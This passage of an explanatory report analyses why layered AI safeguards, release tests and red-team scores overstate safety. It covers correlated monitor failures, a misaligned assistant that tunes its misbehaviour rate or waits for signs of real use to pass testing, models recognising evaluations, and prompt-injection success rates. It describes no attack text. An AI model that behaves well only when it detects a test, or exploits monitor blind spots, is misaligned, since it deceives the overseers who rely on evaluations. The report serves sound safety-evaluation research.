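A similar problem affects an argument about repeated attempts. In the pilot report, Anthropic wrote that catching even a low percentage of certain sabotage attempts would probably be enough, because a few clear cases would lead the company to withdraw or change the model. Its August argument about harm that can still be reversed also depends on the model trying many times. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability 10%, independently, then 30 attempts will all escape only 4% of the time. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has found a blind spot where the monitor catches nothing, and that otherwise the monitor catches 12.5% of attempts. The average for a single attempt is still 10%, but all 30 escape 21% of the time. More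 attempts would hardly lower that figure, which can never fall below 20%.

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR's staff also reviewed the argument, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Reviewers can check an argument that way, but they would need data from the layers themselves to find out how often the layers fail together.

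### Filters that were not running

Anthropic's protection against misuse by people is more like the redundant safety channels of a reactor, and most of what engineers know about those channels applies directly. Anthropic lists classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful ones that search afterwards for attempts to get around the safeguards. But a channel only protects if it is connected, and Anthropic lets some users have models without the blocking classifiers, so that layer does not protect against misuse by those users.

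The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the coverage of Anthropic's blocking classifiers. Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but did not run them on its contractors' chats until April 2026. The company has accepted that this makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. It is right to raise that estimate, because whatever let one gap last for eleven months may have let others last too.

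Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 2% of dangerous requests bypass it. It then misses about 3% overall. If a second filter of the same quality sits at the same point, the same 2% will bypass it too, so about 2% of dangerous requests will get past both. Treating the filters as independent and squaring the 3% would give 0.09%. Testing either filter only on the requests it checks would not reveal the shared bypass.

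### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Many of these layers are AI models that check other AI models. A second model is a useful check on the first if the two make different mistakes, and developers might hope to achieve this by buying the second from another company.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, where most questions have more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

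When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate. On the Helm figures, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would be expected to agree about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

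Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. They took how often two models agree, subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divided by the largest value that difference could take. A score of zero means the models agree only as much as chance predicts. They too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and every judge tended to favour models similar to itself. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

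The models in both studies are from 2025 or earlier. If models have continued to become more alike as they become more capable, today's models would be more alike than these, though answering multiple-choice questions is a very different task from catching sabotage.

Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, so a safety case shouldn't use it as the chance that the second model fails when the first has failed. If two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions, and they might give the same wrong answer on six of them. Another two models with the same error rate might both be wrong on 90 questions and give the same wrong answer on 54. Both pairs agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, but the chance that the second model is wrong when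 the first is wrong is 10% for the first pair and 90% for the other.

The 60% does matter when one model checks another by comparing answers. The checker approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it would approve 6% of the first model's errors in one example and 54% in the other. Calculating this share requires both the chance that the checker also errs and the chance that it then makes the same mistake.

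Error consistency, an older measure that Goel and colleagues built on, would give the missing probability. It measures how often two models are both right or both wrong, corrected for chance. If each model is wrong on 10% of questions and their error consistency is 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7% of questions, so when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 37% of the time.

For a safety case, the most useful measurement would be to collect the dangerous cases that the first layer missed, run the second layer on them, and count how many it also misses. Developers would need a lot of cases. If the first layer misses one in 1,000 dangerous cases, it takes about 100,000 of them to collect 100 misses. Developers would also need a way to identify those misses without relying on the first layer alone, such as running both layers on every case and checking the results against the known answer.

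### Shared weaknesses in training

Monitors and filters catch bad behaviour, but developers also rely on training to make it rare. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for aligning AI, or making it pursue the aims its developers intend. For each technique, they considered seven conditions that might make it fail.

Three of the techniques share almost all their weaknesses. These are training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail if capabilities advance too far or too suddenly, if a model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. They could also fail if later training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much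 more widely, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. The last condition threatens all seven techniques except Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but have no goals of their own.

Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers alter the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering might not. They also expect representation engineering to cope better with sudden advances, and it doesn't depend on judging answers. Together the two would cover almost everything on the list except poor generalisation from training. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two can be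 combined.

The comparison consists of judgements that its authors call exploratory, and some of them are unsettled. The table marks iterated amplification, where people break tasks into pieces for weaker AIs to solve and then train stronger AIs on the results, as safe from deception and from collusion between AIs, but the text suggests that it may be prone to both. Shared weaknesses alone also don't establish how correlated the techniques' failures are. To work that out, we would need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it, as with the hard demands in the previous section.

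### Repairing a claim with the beta factor

When reliability engineers know that layers share causes of failure but can't list them all, they often use the beta-factor method, which dates from the 1970s. Let Q be the probability that a layer fails. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of Q that comes from causes that make every layer fail at once. The rest of each layer's failures are independent. For two equally good layers:

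P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both layers fail, and the second is the probability that both fail from separate causes. Dividing by Q gives the probability that the second layer fails when the first has failed, which is β plus a small amount for coincidence. The share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses, described above, is therefore almost a direct estimate of β.

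The monitor and the code review from the start of this section each miss 1% of attempts. The table adds a third layer with the same miss rate.

| β | Both layers fail, per million attempts | Chance that the second fails after the first | All three layers fail, per million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 2% | 101 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 11% | 1,001 |
| 50% | 5,025 | 50% | 5,000 |
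| 100% | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

The original claim was that each layer misses one attempt in 100, so one in 10,000 gets past both. A repaired version would add that up to a tenth of the misses may have a cause that defeats both layers, so up to about one in 925 gets past both, about 11 times the original risk. If the developer needs a figure of one in 5,000, the share of misses with a common cause (β) can be at most about 1%. The developer then has to show that the code review misses no more than about 2% of what the monitor missed, which can be tested.

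Engineers often use β values between about 1% and 10% for hardware, based on records of past failures. AI safeguards have no comparable records, so a safety case would do better to show the result for several values than to pick one. In the example of two filters at the same point, where 2% of requests bypassed both, β was about two-thirds.

The method is crude. It was devised for identical parts, so if the layers differ in quality, the analyst has to decide which layer's failure rate to multiply by β. It also assumes that any shared cause defeats every layer, so in the table a third layer barely helps once β reaches 10%. In the example of easy and hard demands, by contrast, a third channel still made accidents ten times rarer. More elaborate versions of the method use separate fractions for causes that defeat two layers and causes that defeat three, but estimating those fractions also requires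 data.

### Why correlated layers are still worth having

With β at 10%, two layers fail about one-ninth as often as one. Even if the second layer misses half of what the first missed, adding it halves the risk. If adding a layer doesn't change how anyone behaves or how the other layers work, it can't increase the risk, and it is useless only if it fails whenever all the others do.

Dung and Mai defend layering on these grounds, although their paper is mostly about its weaknesses. They argue that no single technique is reliable enough for catastrophic risks, so developers have to combine several. Their example is ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Real layers will be somewhere in between, so layering can still help a lot even if the independent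 figure is too low by a factor of a million.

The correlation also affects which layer to add. Suppose the existing layer misses 1% of attempts, and a developer can add one of two others. The first misses only 1% of all attempts, but half of those that get past the existing layer. The second misses 10% of all attempts, including 10% of those that get past the existing layer. The first looks ten times better when tested alone, but one attempt in 200 would get past both it and the existing layer, compared with one in 1,000 for the second. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that research on a less reliable technique can deserve priority over research on a more reliable one if the less reliable technique fails in different circumstances.

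## What does a clean test record say about an AI that was released because of it?

Many developers have a release gate, meaning they release a system only if it passes stated tests. Every system released this way has therefore passed. Passing is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe AI would have been likely to fail, and some kinds of unsafe AI would hardly ever fail.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had gone beyond its authorised scope in 0% of cases in one test, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Six days after the release, the company revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI told readers to weigh the results together with its findings on whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

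### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strong the evidence from a clean record is in a simple case. A company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, meaning here that it wants to write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it writes secure code every time. People then use it 10,000 times. An aligned assistant always passes, so the likelihood ratio for "misaligned" is the chance that a misaligned assistant passes.

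Suppose first that a misaligned assistant has a fixed 1% chance of writing insecure code on each task. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The odds that the released assistant is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that the assistant chooses how often to misbehave, but cannot tell tests from real use. If it misbehaves often, the company will catch it, and if it never misbehaves, it gains nothing from being released. Say that it values each insecure program in real use at 1, and values secure programs, or not being released at all, at 0. If it misbehaves with probability p on every task, its expected gain is:

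(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing, and the rest is the expected number of insecure programs it will write after release. The product is largest when p is 1/1,001. The assistant then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)^1000, or about 37%. The odds of misalignment after a clean record are 0.37 to 1, a probability of 27%.

Finally, suppose that a misaligned assistant always knows when it is being tested, and writes secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards. It is then as certain to pass as an aligned assistant, so the likelihood ratio is one and the probability of misalignment stays at 50%.

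| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Probability of misalignment after release | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses, if misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaves on a fixed 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate, cannot recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |

The misaligned assistant in the middle row would still pass about 37% of the time with 100 tests or 100,000, because it would adjust its rate of writing insecure programs to the number of tests. Extra tests therefore leave the probability of misalignment at 27%, but they reduce the damage. A misaligned assistant that passed 100 tests would write about 100 insecure programs, while one that passed 100,000 would probably write none.

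The 37% also depends heavily on the assistant's preferences. If it disliked writing secure code after release by a thousandth of what it gains from an insecure program, its best rate of misbehavior would double and it would pass only 14% of the time. If it liked writing secure code by the same amount, it would do best never to misbehave.

Nobody knows which row applies. Suppose the 50% chance of misalignment is divided equally among the three kinds. After a clean record, the probability of misalignment is 31%, and the kind that recognises tests accounts for 73% of that, up from one third before testing. The tests have removed none of that kind but nearly all the assistants of the first kind. A misaligned AI that passes a gate is therefore more likely than the average misaligned AI to be one that the gate cannot detect.

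The calculation also assumes that an aligned assistant never fails a test. If it made an honest mistake on one task in 1,000, it too would pass only 37% of the time, and a clean record would no longer help distinguish it from the assistant that chooses its rate. The company would need to tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones. It would also need to notice the harm, and Kovařík and colleagues say a misaligned AI would prefer sabotage that the tester mistakes for good work.

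### When more tests add nothing

A misaligned AI can get through release testing without recognising every test. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that usually cannot tell whether it is being tested or is in real use, but sometimes sees a sign that occurs only in one or the other. It remembers nothing from one task to the next. If it is misaligned, it will behave well when it sees a sign of a test and badly when it sees a sign of real use. What it does when it sees no sign depends on which kind of sign is common.

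If real use usually contains a sign that it is real, a task without that sign is probably a test, so the AI does best to behave well. It passes however many tests the company runs, then misbehaves later whenever it sees the sign. If instead tests usually contain a sign that they are tests, a task without that sign is probably real, and the AI may do best to risk misbehaving. A test that lacks the sign can then catch it, so running more tests helps.

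The signs of real use can be quite rare. If they appear in 1% of real tasks and never in tests, an AI with the same preferences as the assistant above will pass every test and write about 100 insecure programs in 10,000 uses. The assistant with the fixed 1% rate would do as much damage, but the tests would almost certainly catch it, whereas they cannot catch this AI. With 1,000 tests, the AI does better by waiting for a sign as long as signs appear in more than about one real task in 1,000.

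Kovařík and colleagues call these models basic illustrations and warn against treating results about them as results about the world. The opposite mistake would be to use the first row of the table without saying so. People do this when they assume that a bad AI would have needed independent luck to pass each test.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognizes tests by showing it transcripts and asking whether each one comes from a test. A common score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

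In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and tried 12 models on them. They chose up to five yes-or-no questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each company (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) scored highest in its family.

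The scores of 0.76 and 0.89 may not sound alarming, but an AI that is waiting for a clear sign needs only a few real tasks that look nothing like tests. As a rough illustration, suppose that a model's ratings of tests and of real tasks follow two bell curves with the same spread. The model misbehaves only when a task looks so real that it would run a 1% risk of being caught in 1,000 tests. At a score of 0.76 it could misbehave in about 5 of 10,000 real uses, and at 0.89 in about 57. If it could not tell the two apart at all, the same 1% risk would allow it about one chance in ten of a single misbehaviour. (The published scores don't show whether the extremes of the real curves look like this, and five yes-or-no questions are too coarse to find out.)

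Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly and the question doesn't distort the comparison. They also found that about 11% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts came from which model had written them. Every judge rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use. The real conversations in the study came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

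Counting how often models mention a test in their written reasoning gives a lower bound on how often they recognise one, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw the share of such mentions rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the news site Forkast reports that the testing company Apollo Research later found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model's internal activity suggested it was privately considering whether this was a test. Anthropic also describes the test awareness of its later model Mythos 5 as significant and not always put into words.

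### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A release test loses its value only if models behave differently when they recognize it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, models said they suspected a test in 19% of dangerous tasks that needed a single reply and in 6% of those where they kept acting and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it was suspicious and 39% of the others.

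Like the barometer example in the first section, this comparison is only observational. Perhaps the more blatant dangers made the model both suspicious and careful, in which case removing the suspicion would change little. Suspicion also doesn't always make the model more cautious. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

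Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to voice awareness of a test, it in some cases became more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another, on open-weight models, in which the effect was small at most. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states largely separated tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

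The table's third row, in which the AI recognises every test and always exploits this, is therefore too pessimistic for current models. But a developer can't use the first row without showing that recognising tests has little effect on the behaviour in question.

Some testers have responded by declining to count a clean result. Anthropic withheld its full results on whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail or worse in staged scenarios, explaining that the model had often said it was being tested and that the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment for the same reason. This is the right decision if a safe model and an unsafe one would both have passed.

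### Limits on testing from the outside

Tests can miss what a system does in use even if the system has no strategy. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and bought by someone who drives in snow on almost every trip. Inputs that cause unsafe behaviour, which Srivastava calls triggers, make up a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of real ones. On every other input, the system behaves exactly like a safe one, and a black-box tester sees only inputs and outputs.

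If one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, a tester who picks inputs at random needs 1,000 tests on average to hit one. The tester needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting at least one, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. If only one input in 10,000 is a trigger, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing every trigger. When that happens, an unsafe system produces the same record as a safe one, and no analysis of the record can tell them apart.

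Srivastava turns this into a limit on how accurate any estimate can be. Measure harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and let L be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the harm in real use from m random tests, its average error for at least one of the two systems will be no smaller than:

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 in 10,000 test inputs but half of real uses, and always causes the maximum harm. After 1,000 tests, the limit is about 0.11, so the tester's estimate would be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the systems.

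Real testers use earlier answers to look for weaknesses instead of picking inputs at random. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if the triggers are scattered unpredictably among all inputs, because every choice then has the same small chance of hitting one. However, such triggers are expected to be just as rare in real use, so the guaranteed error is tiny, about 0.002 percentage points in a case like the one above. To get a large gap between tests and use despite a clever tester, he needs triggers that work like passwords, which the people or programs using the system can produce but the tester can't in any reasonable time. He proves that such systems exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, so long as the tester has no access to the function that checks the password.

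These are worst cases, and someone might have to build such a system deliberately. A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. In practice, the hard part is thinking of the right condition, and a long clean record in other conditions can't replace a test in that one.

Looking inside the system can help testers estimate how often a trigger appears in real use, however rare it was in the tests. Suppose a probe of the model's internal activity correctly classifies 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs. A tester could run it on 10,000 real inputs, correct for its known errors, and estimate the trigger's frequency with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of at most 0.6 percentage points. But the tester needs real inputs, which may be scarce before release, and has to know how accurate the probe is on behaviour that nobody may have seen yet.

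### Choosing the version with the best score

In the example so far, the company tests one AI and decides whether to release it. Companies also train several versions and pick the one that does best on the tests, which creates a selection effect even if no version can tell when it is being tested.

Suppose a company has ten versions of an AI that each misbehave on 5% of inputs, and it tests each on a separate set of 1,000 random prompts. By luck, some versions will misbehave on fewer than 50 prompts and some on more, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The company releases the version with the lowest measured rate, which on average is about 3.9%. After release, that version still misbehaves on 5% of inputs.

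Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures and gives a short proof. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of two options looks, on average, 0.56 standard errors better than it is. The gap is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. This bias comes from looking only at the winner, since each score is unbiased on its own.

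This happens in general because the version with the best score scores at least as well as the truly safest version but is no safer. Its score must therefore overstate its safety by at least as much as the safest version's score does. The company can't reliably tell which version is safest, but that is fixed before the test, so the safest version's score is right on average. On average, the best score is therefore correct or too good.

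The bias is smaller when the versions really differ in safety, because the company is then more likely to pick a version because it is the safest, not because it got lucky in testing. Smith and Winkler originally overstated how quickly the bias shrinks, and their *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) gives new figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a gap of one standard error between neighbours, the winner looks 0.54 standard errors too good, not 0.22 as first published. With a gap of two standard errors, it looks 0.21 too good.

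Testing every version on the same prompts also reduces the bias. If the prompts happen to be easy, they improve every version's score equally and don't affect which one wins. The winner's score is still too good, but the company's choice has not added to the error.

A similar bias can exaggerate progress from one model to the next. OpenAI says it built some safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and designed one set of attacks to defeat earlier models. It warns that results on these tests do not represent ordinary use. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of all prompts, but the new one fails on only half of the prompts that the old one fails on. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%, although they are equally safe. The gap between 48% and 0% for Sol and Astra may also be partly due to this bias,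 if OpenAI chose the scenarios because Sol had trouble with them.

### Shrinking the score and testing again

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand. With bell curves, the formula is:

adjusted score = average + (score − average) × T² / (T² + S²)

Here T is the spread of the versions' true safety, and S is the standard error of the test. If T equals S, the fraction is one half, and a winner that scored 3.9% when the average was 5% gets an adjusted score of about 4.5%. If all versions are equally safe, T is zero and the adjusted score is 5%. The adjustment doesn't change which version ranks best when all have had the same amount of testing. It can change the choice when one version has had 100 tests and another 10,000, because it pulls the first version's score much further toward the average.

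Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this calculation should come from. One answer is to estimate the spread from the scores of all the versions together, using a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes two papers that took this approach. With only ten versions, the estimate will be rough, and if the developer publishes only the winner's score, no one else can make it.

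It is simpler to run the winner on another 1,000 prompts that played no part in choosing it. The new score is right on average, and in the example it would be 5%. OpenAI does something similar when it tests Astra with attacks from a program that supplied none of Astra's training data. But if a company keeps rejecting versions until one also passes the second test, that test has become part of the selection.

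A fresh test doesn't correct an error that every test shares. If the model recognised the first set of prompts as a test, it will probably recognise the second. The format of the questions can also affect the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that measured safety typically changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points when the same questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice, much more than the 1.1-point bias from choosing among ten versions. A developer who tries several formats and reports the most flattering one could therefore overstate safety far more than one who tries several versions. The paper also concludes that a single combined safety score is too unreliable a basis for deciding whether to release a model.

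### When any of ten developers can release

Several developers may be able to release practically the same kind of system, each with its own gate. Suppose the system is unsafe and each of ten developers has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one clears it is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem for any action that several people could each take alone. In its model, everyone wants what is best for all, and nobody is biased. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the action is taken. If the true value is one standard error below zero, a single person wrongly acts 16% of the time, and the chance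 that at least one of four people does so is about 50%.

An AI's release is weaker evidence that it is safe when any one of several developers could have released it. Suppose ten developers independently judge a system that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each would clear it with probability 80% if it is safe and 5% if it is unsafe. If we pick one developer beforehand and learn that it cleared the system, the probability that the system is unsafe falls to 6%. If we learn only that at least one of the ten cleared it, the probability falls to 29%. If we learn that one cleared it and the other nine refused, the system is almost certainly unsafe.

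The developers' judgements are probably correlated, since they use similar tests. This correlation makes a wrong release less likely, because one developer's mistake is enough to cause it, although correlated failures weaken layers of protection. If all ten developers made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would be 5%.

A developer can correct for the curse without talking to the others. It can assume that its own estimate is the most optimistic of the ten and ask what the system is probably like in that case, as a sensible bidder at an auction asks what an item is worth if everyone else has bid less. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the best rule for two people is to act only if the estimate is at least 0.54 standard errors above zero. For four people, the threshold is 1 standard error.

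They also suggest sharing evidence, following existing laws or conventions, and holding a majority vote. If ten developers voted and each had an independent 5% chance of error, at least six would wrongly clear the unsafe system only about three times in a million. That figure would be much higher if the developers relied on the same tests. People who thought a technology too dangerous may never have developed the ability to use it, so a vote among those who could act would leave out many sceptics. A vote restricted to companies that have built a given kind of AI system would have this problem.

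The main objection is that lone dissenters have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have been so strong in the past that the unilateralist's curse usefully offset them. Their argument would then still support more caution wherever those pressures are weak. A company that expects to profit from being first is instead under pressure to go ahead alone.

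### Why an imperfect gate can still be worth having

These selection effects are not a reason to release an AI untested. If unsafe systems fail a gate more often than safe ones, passing it raises the probability that a system is safe, even if by less than the score suggests. In the model with 1,000 tests, a misaligned assistant that cannot recognise tests fails 63% of the time, and to have even that chance of passing, it has to limit itself to about ten insecure programs in 10,000 uses. Choosing the version with the best score also helps. With three versions one standard error apart, the company picks the safest 73% of the time, compared with 33% if it chose at random.

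But a gate can lose most of its value if a company keeps trying, unless each attempt is a new system whose chance of being safe is independent of earlier failures. Suppose that 30% of systems are unsafe, and that the gate passes 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. A system that passes on the first attempt has a 12.5% chance of being unsafe. If the first version fails and the company trains new ones, each with an independent 70% chance of being safe, the version that finally passes still has a 12.5% chance of being unsafe, however many attempts it took.

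If the company instead makes small changes that leave any underlying flaw in place, an unsafe system will pass by luck at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. An outsider who knows only that some version passed within ten attempts should then put the probability that it is unsafe at 29%, almost the same as before any testing. To judge a clean record, people outside the company would therefore need to know how many earlier versions failed and what the company changed between versions.

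## What do red-team results prove?

Red-teamers look for failures, so they can find faults that a fixed set of tests would miss. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a rate of 0.1% on a set of attacks that try to hijack an AI agent through the material it reads. The older Claude Opus 5 has a rate of 0.4% on the same set.

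A red team's success rate depends on the model, but also on who attacks it, how many tries they get, which requests they make and who decides whether an attempt worked.

### Attackers and their budgets

The 0.1% is the rate for a single attempt. With 15 attempts, the attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. Repeated attempts made a bigger difference against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

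If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts 99% of the time. The real figures are lower, probably because some goals are much harder to reach than others, like the easy and hard demands described earlier. So the success rate for one attempt isn't enough to work out the rate for a persistent attacker.

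The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once. This alone is weak evidence of how safe the models are. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000 of them, and a model with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being hijacked on each attempt would still have had a 98% chance of being hijacked at least once. The number of successful attacks is more informative, and it differed sharply between models.

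Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A model's attack success rate therefore depends partly on which models the attackers practised on. Anthropic's figures use attacks from competitions like this one. The company says models targeted in a competition typically do worse against the resulting attacks because participants tailored them to those models, and it now leaves such models out of its comparison.

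The rate may not describe a single model. In 23% of the test runs for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's filters passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These runs are therefore a fair test of what customers get, but not of Fable 5.1 alone.

### When can two rates be compared?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. It requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that each rate measure its quantity accurately. Medical researchers would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, but red-teamers make similar comparisons.

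One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one on the same model. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the established one had a single try. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an old Llama model the plain requests from another study, 50 times each, without using any attack method. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent power may have come from repetition.

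The choice of requests can also mislead. The same study used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' rules, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about politics and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If a model answers those last two, its answers raise the success rate even though the policy allows them.

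Then somebody has to decide which attempts worked, and this is usually another AI model, called the judge. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average:

reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. If it recognises 76% of the successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 46%. If the figures for the second system are 90% and 30%, it will report 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

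Automatic judges can be very unreliable. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On average, other judges did only slightly better than chance at telling those answers from the rest. The answers all came from four open-weight models. Nobody checked the answers that the first judge had passed, so the study can't show how many harmful answers judges miss.

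A judge's false alarms inflate the measured success rate more when the red team tries each request more times. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 500, and the red team tries each request 392 times on a perfectly safe model, 54% of the requests will be counted as successful attacks.

Even with a good judge, the ranking of models can depend on the kind of test. Conley and Chang (2026) compared leading closed models in *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, which sells security products. The models ranked in a different order in single-message tests than in longer conversations.

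Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that red-teamers define what they are measuring, check that their requests are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. They don't object to red-teaming that only looks for examples of misbehavior. One confirmed success proves that the system can misbehave, even if the measured success rate is unreliable.

### How much evidence is a clean result?

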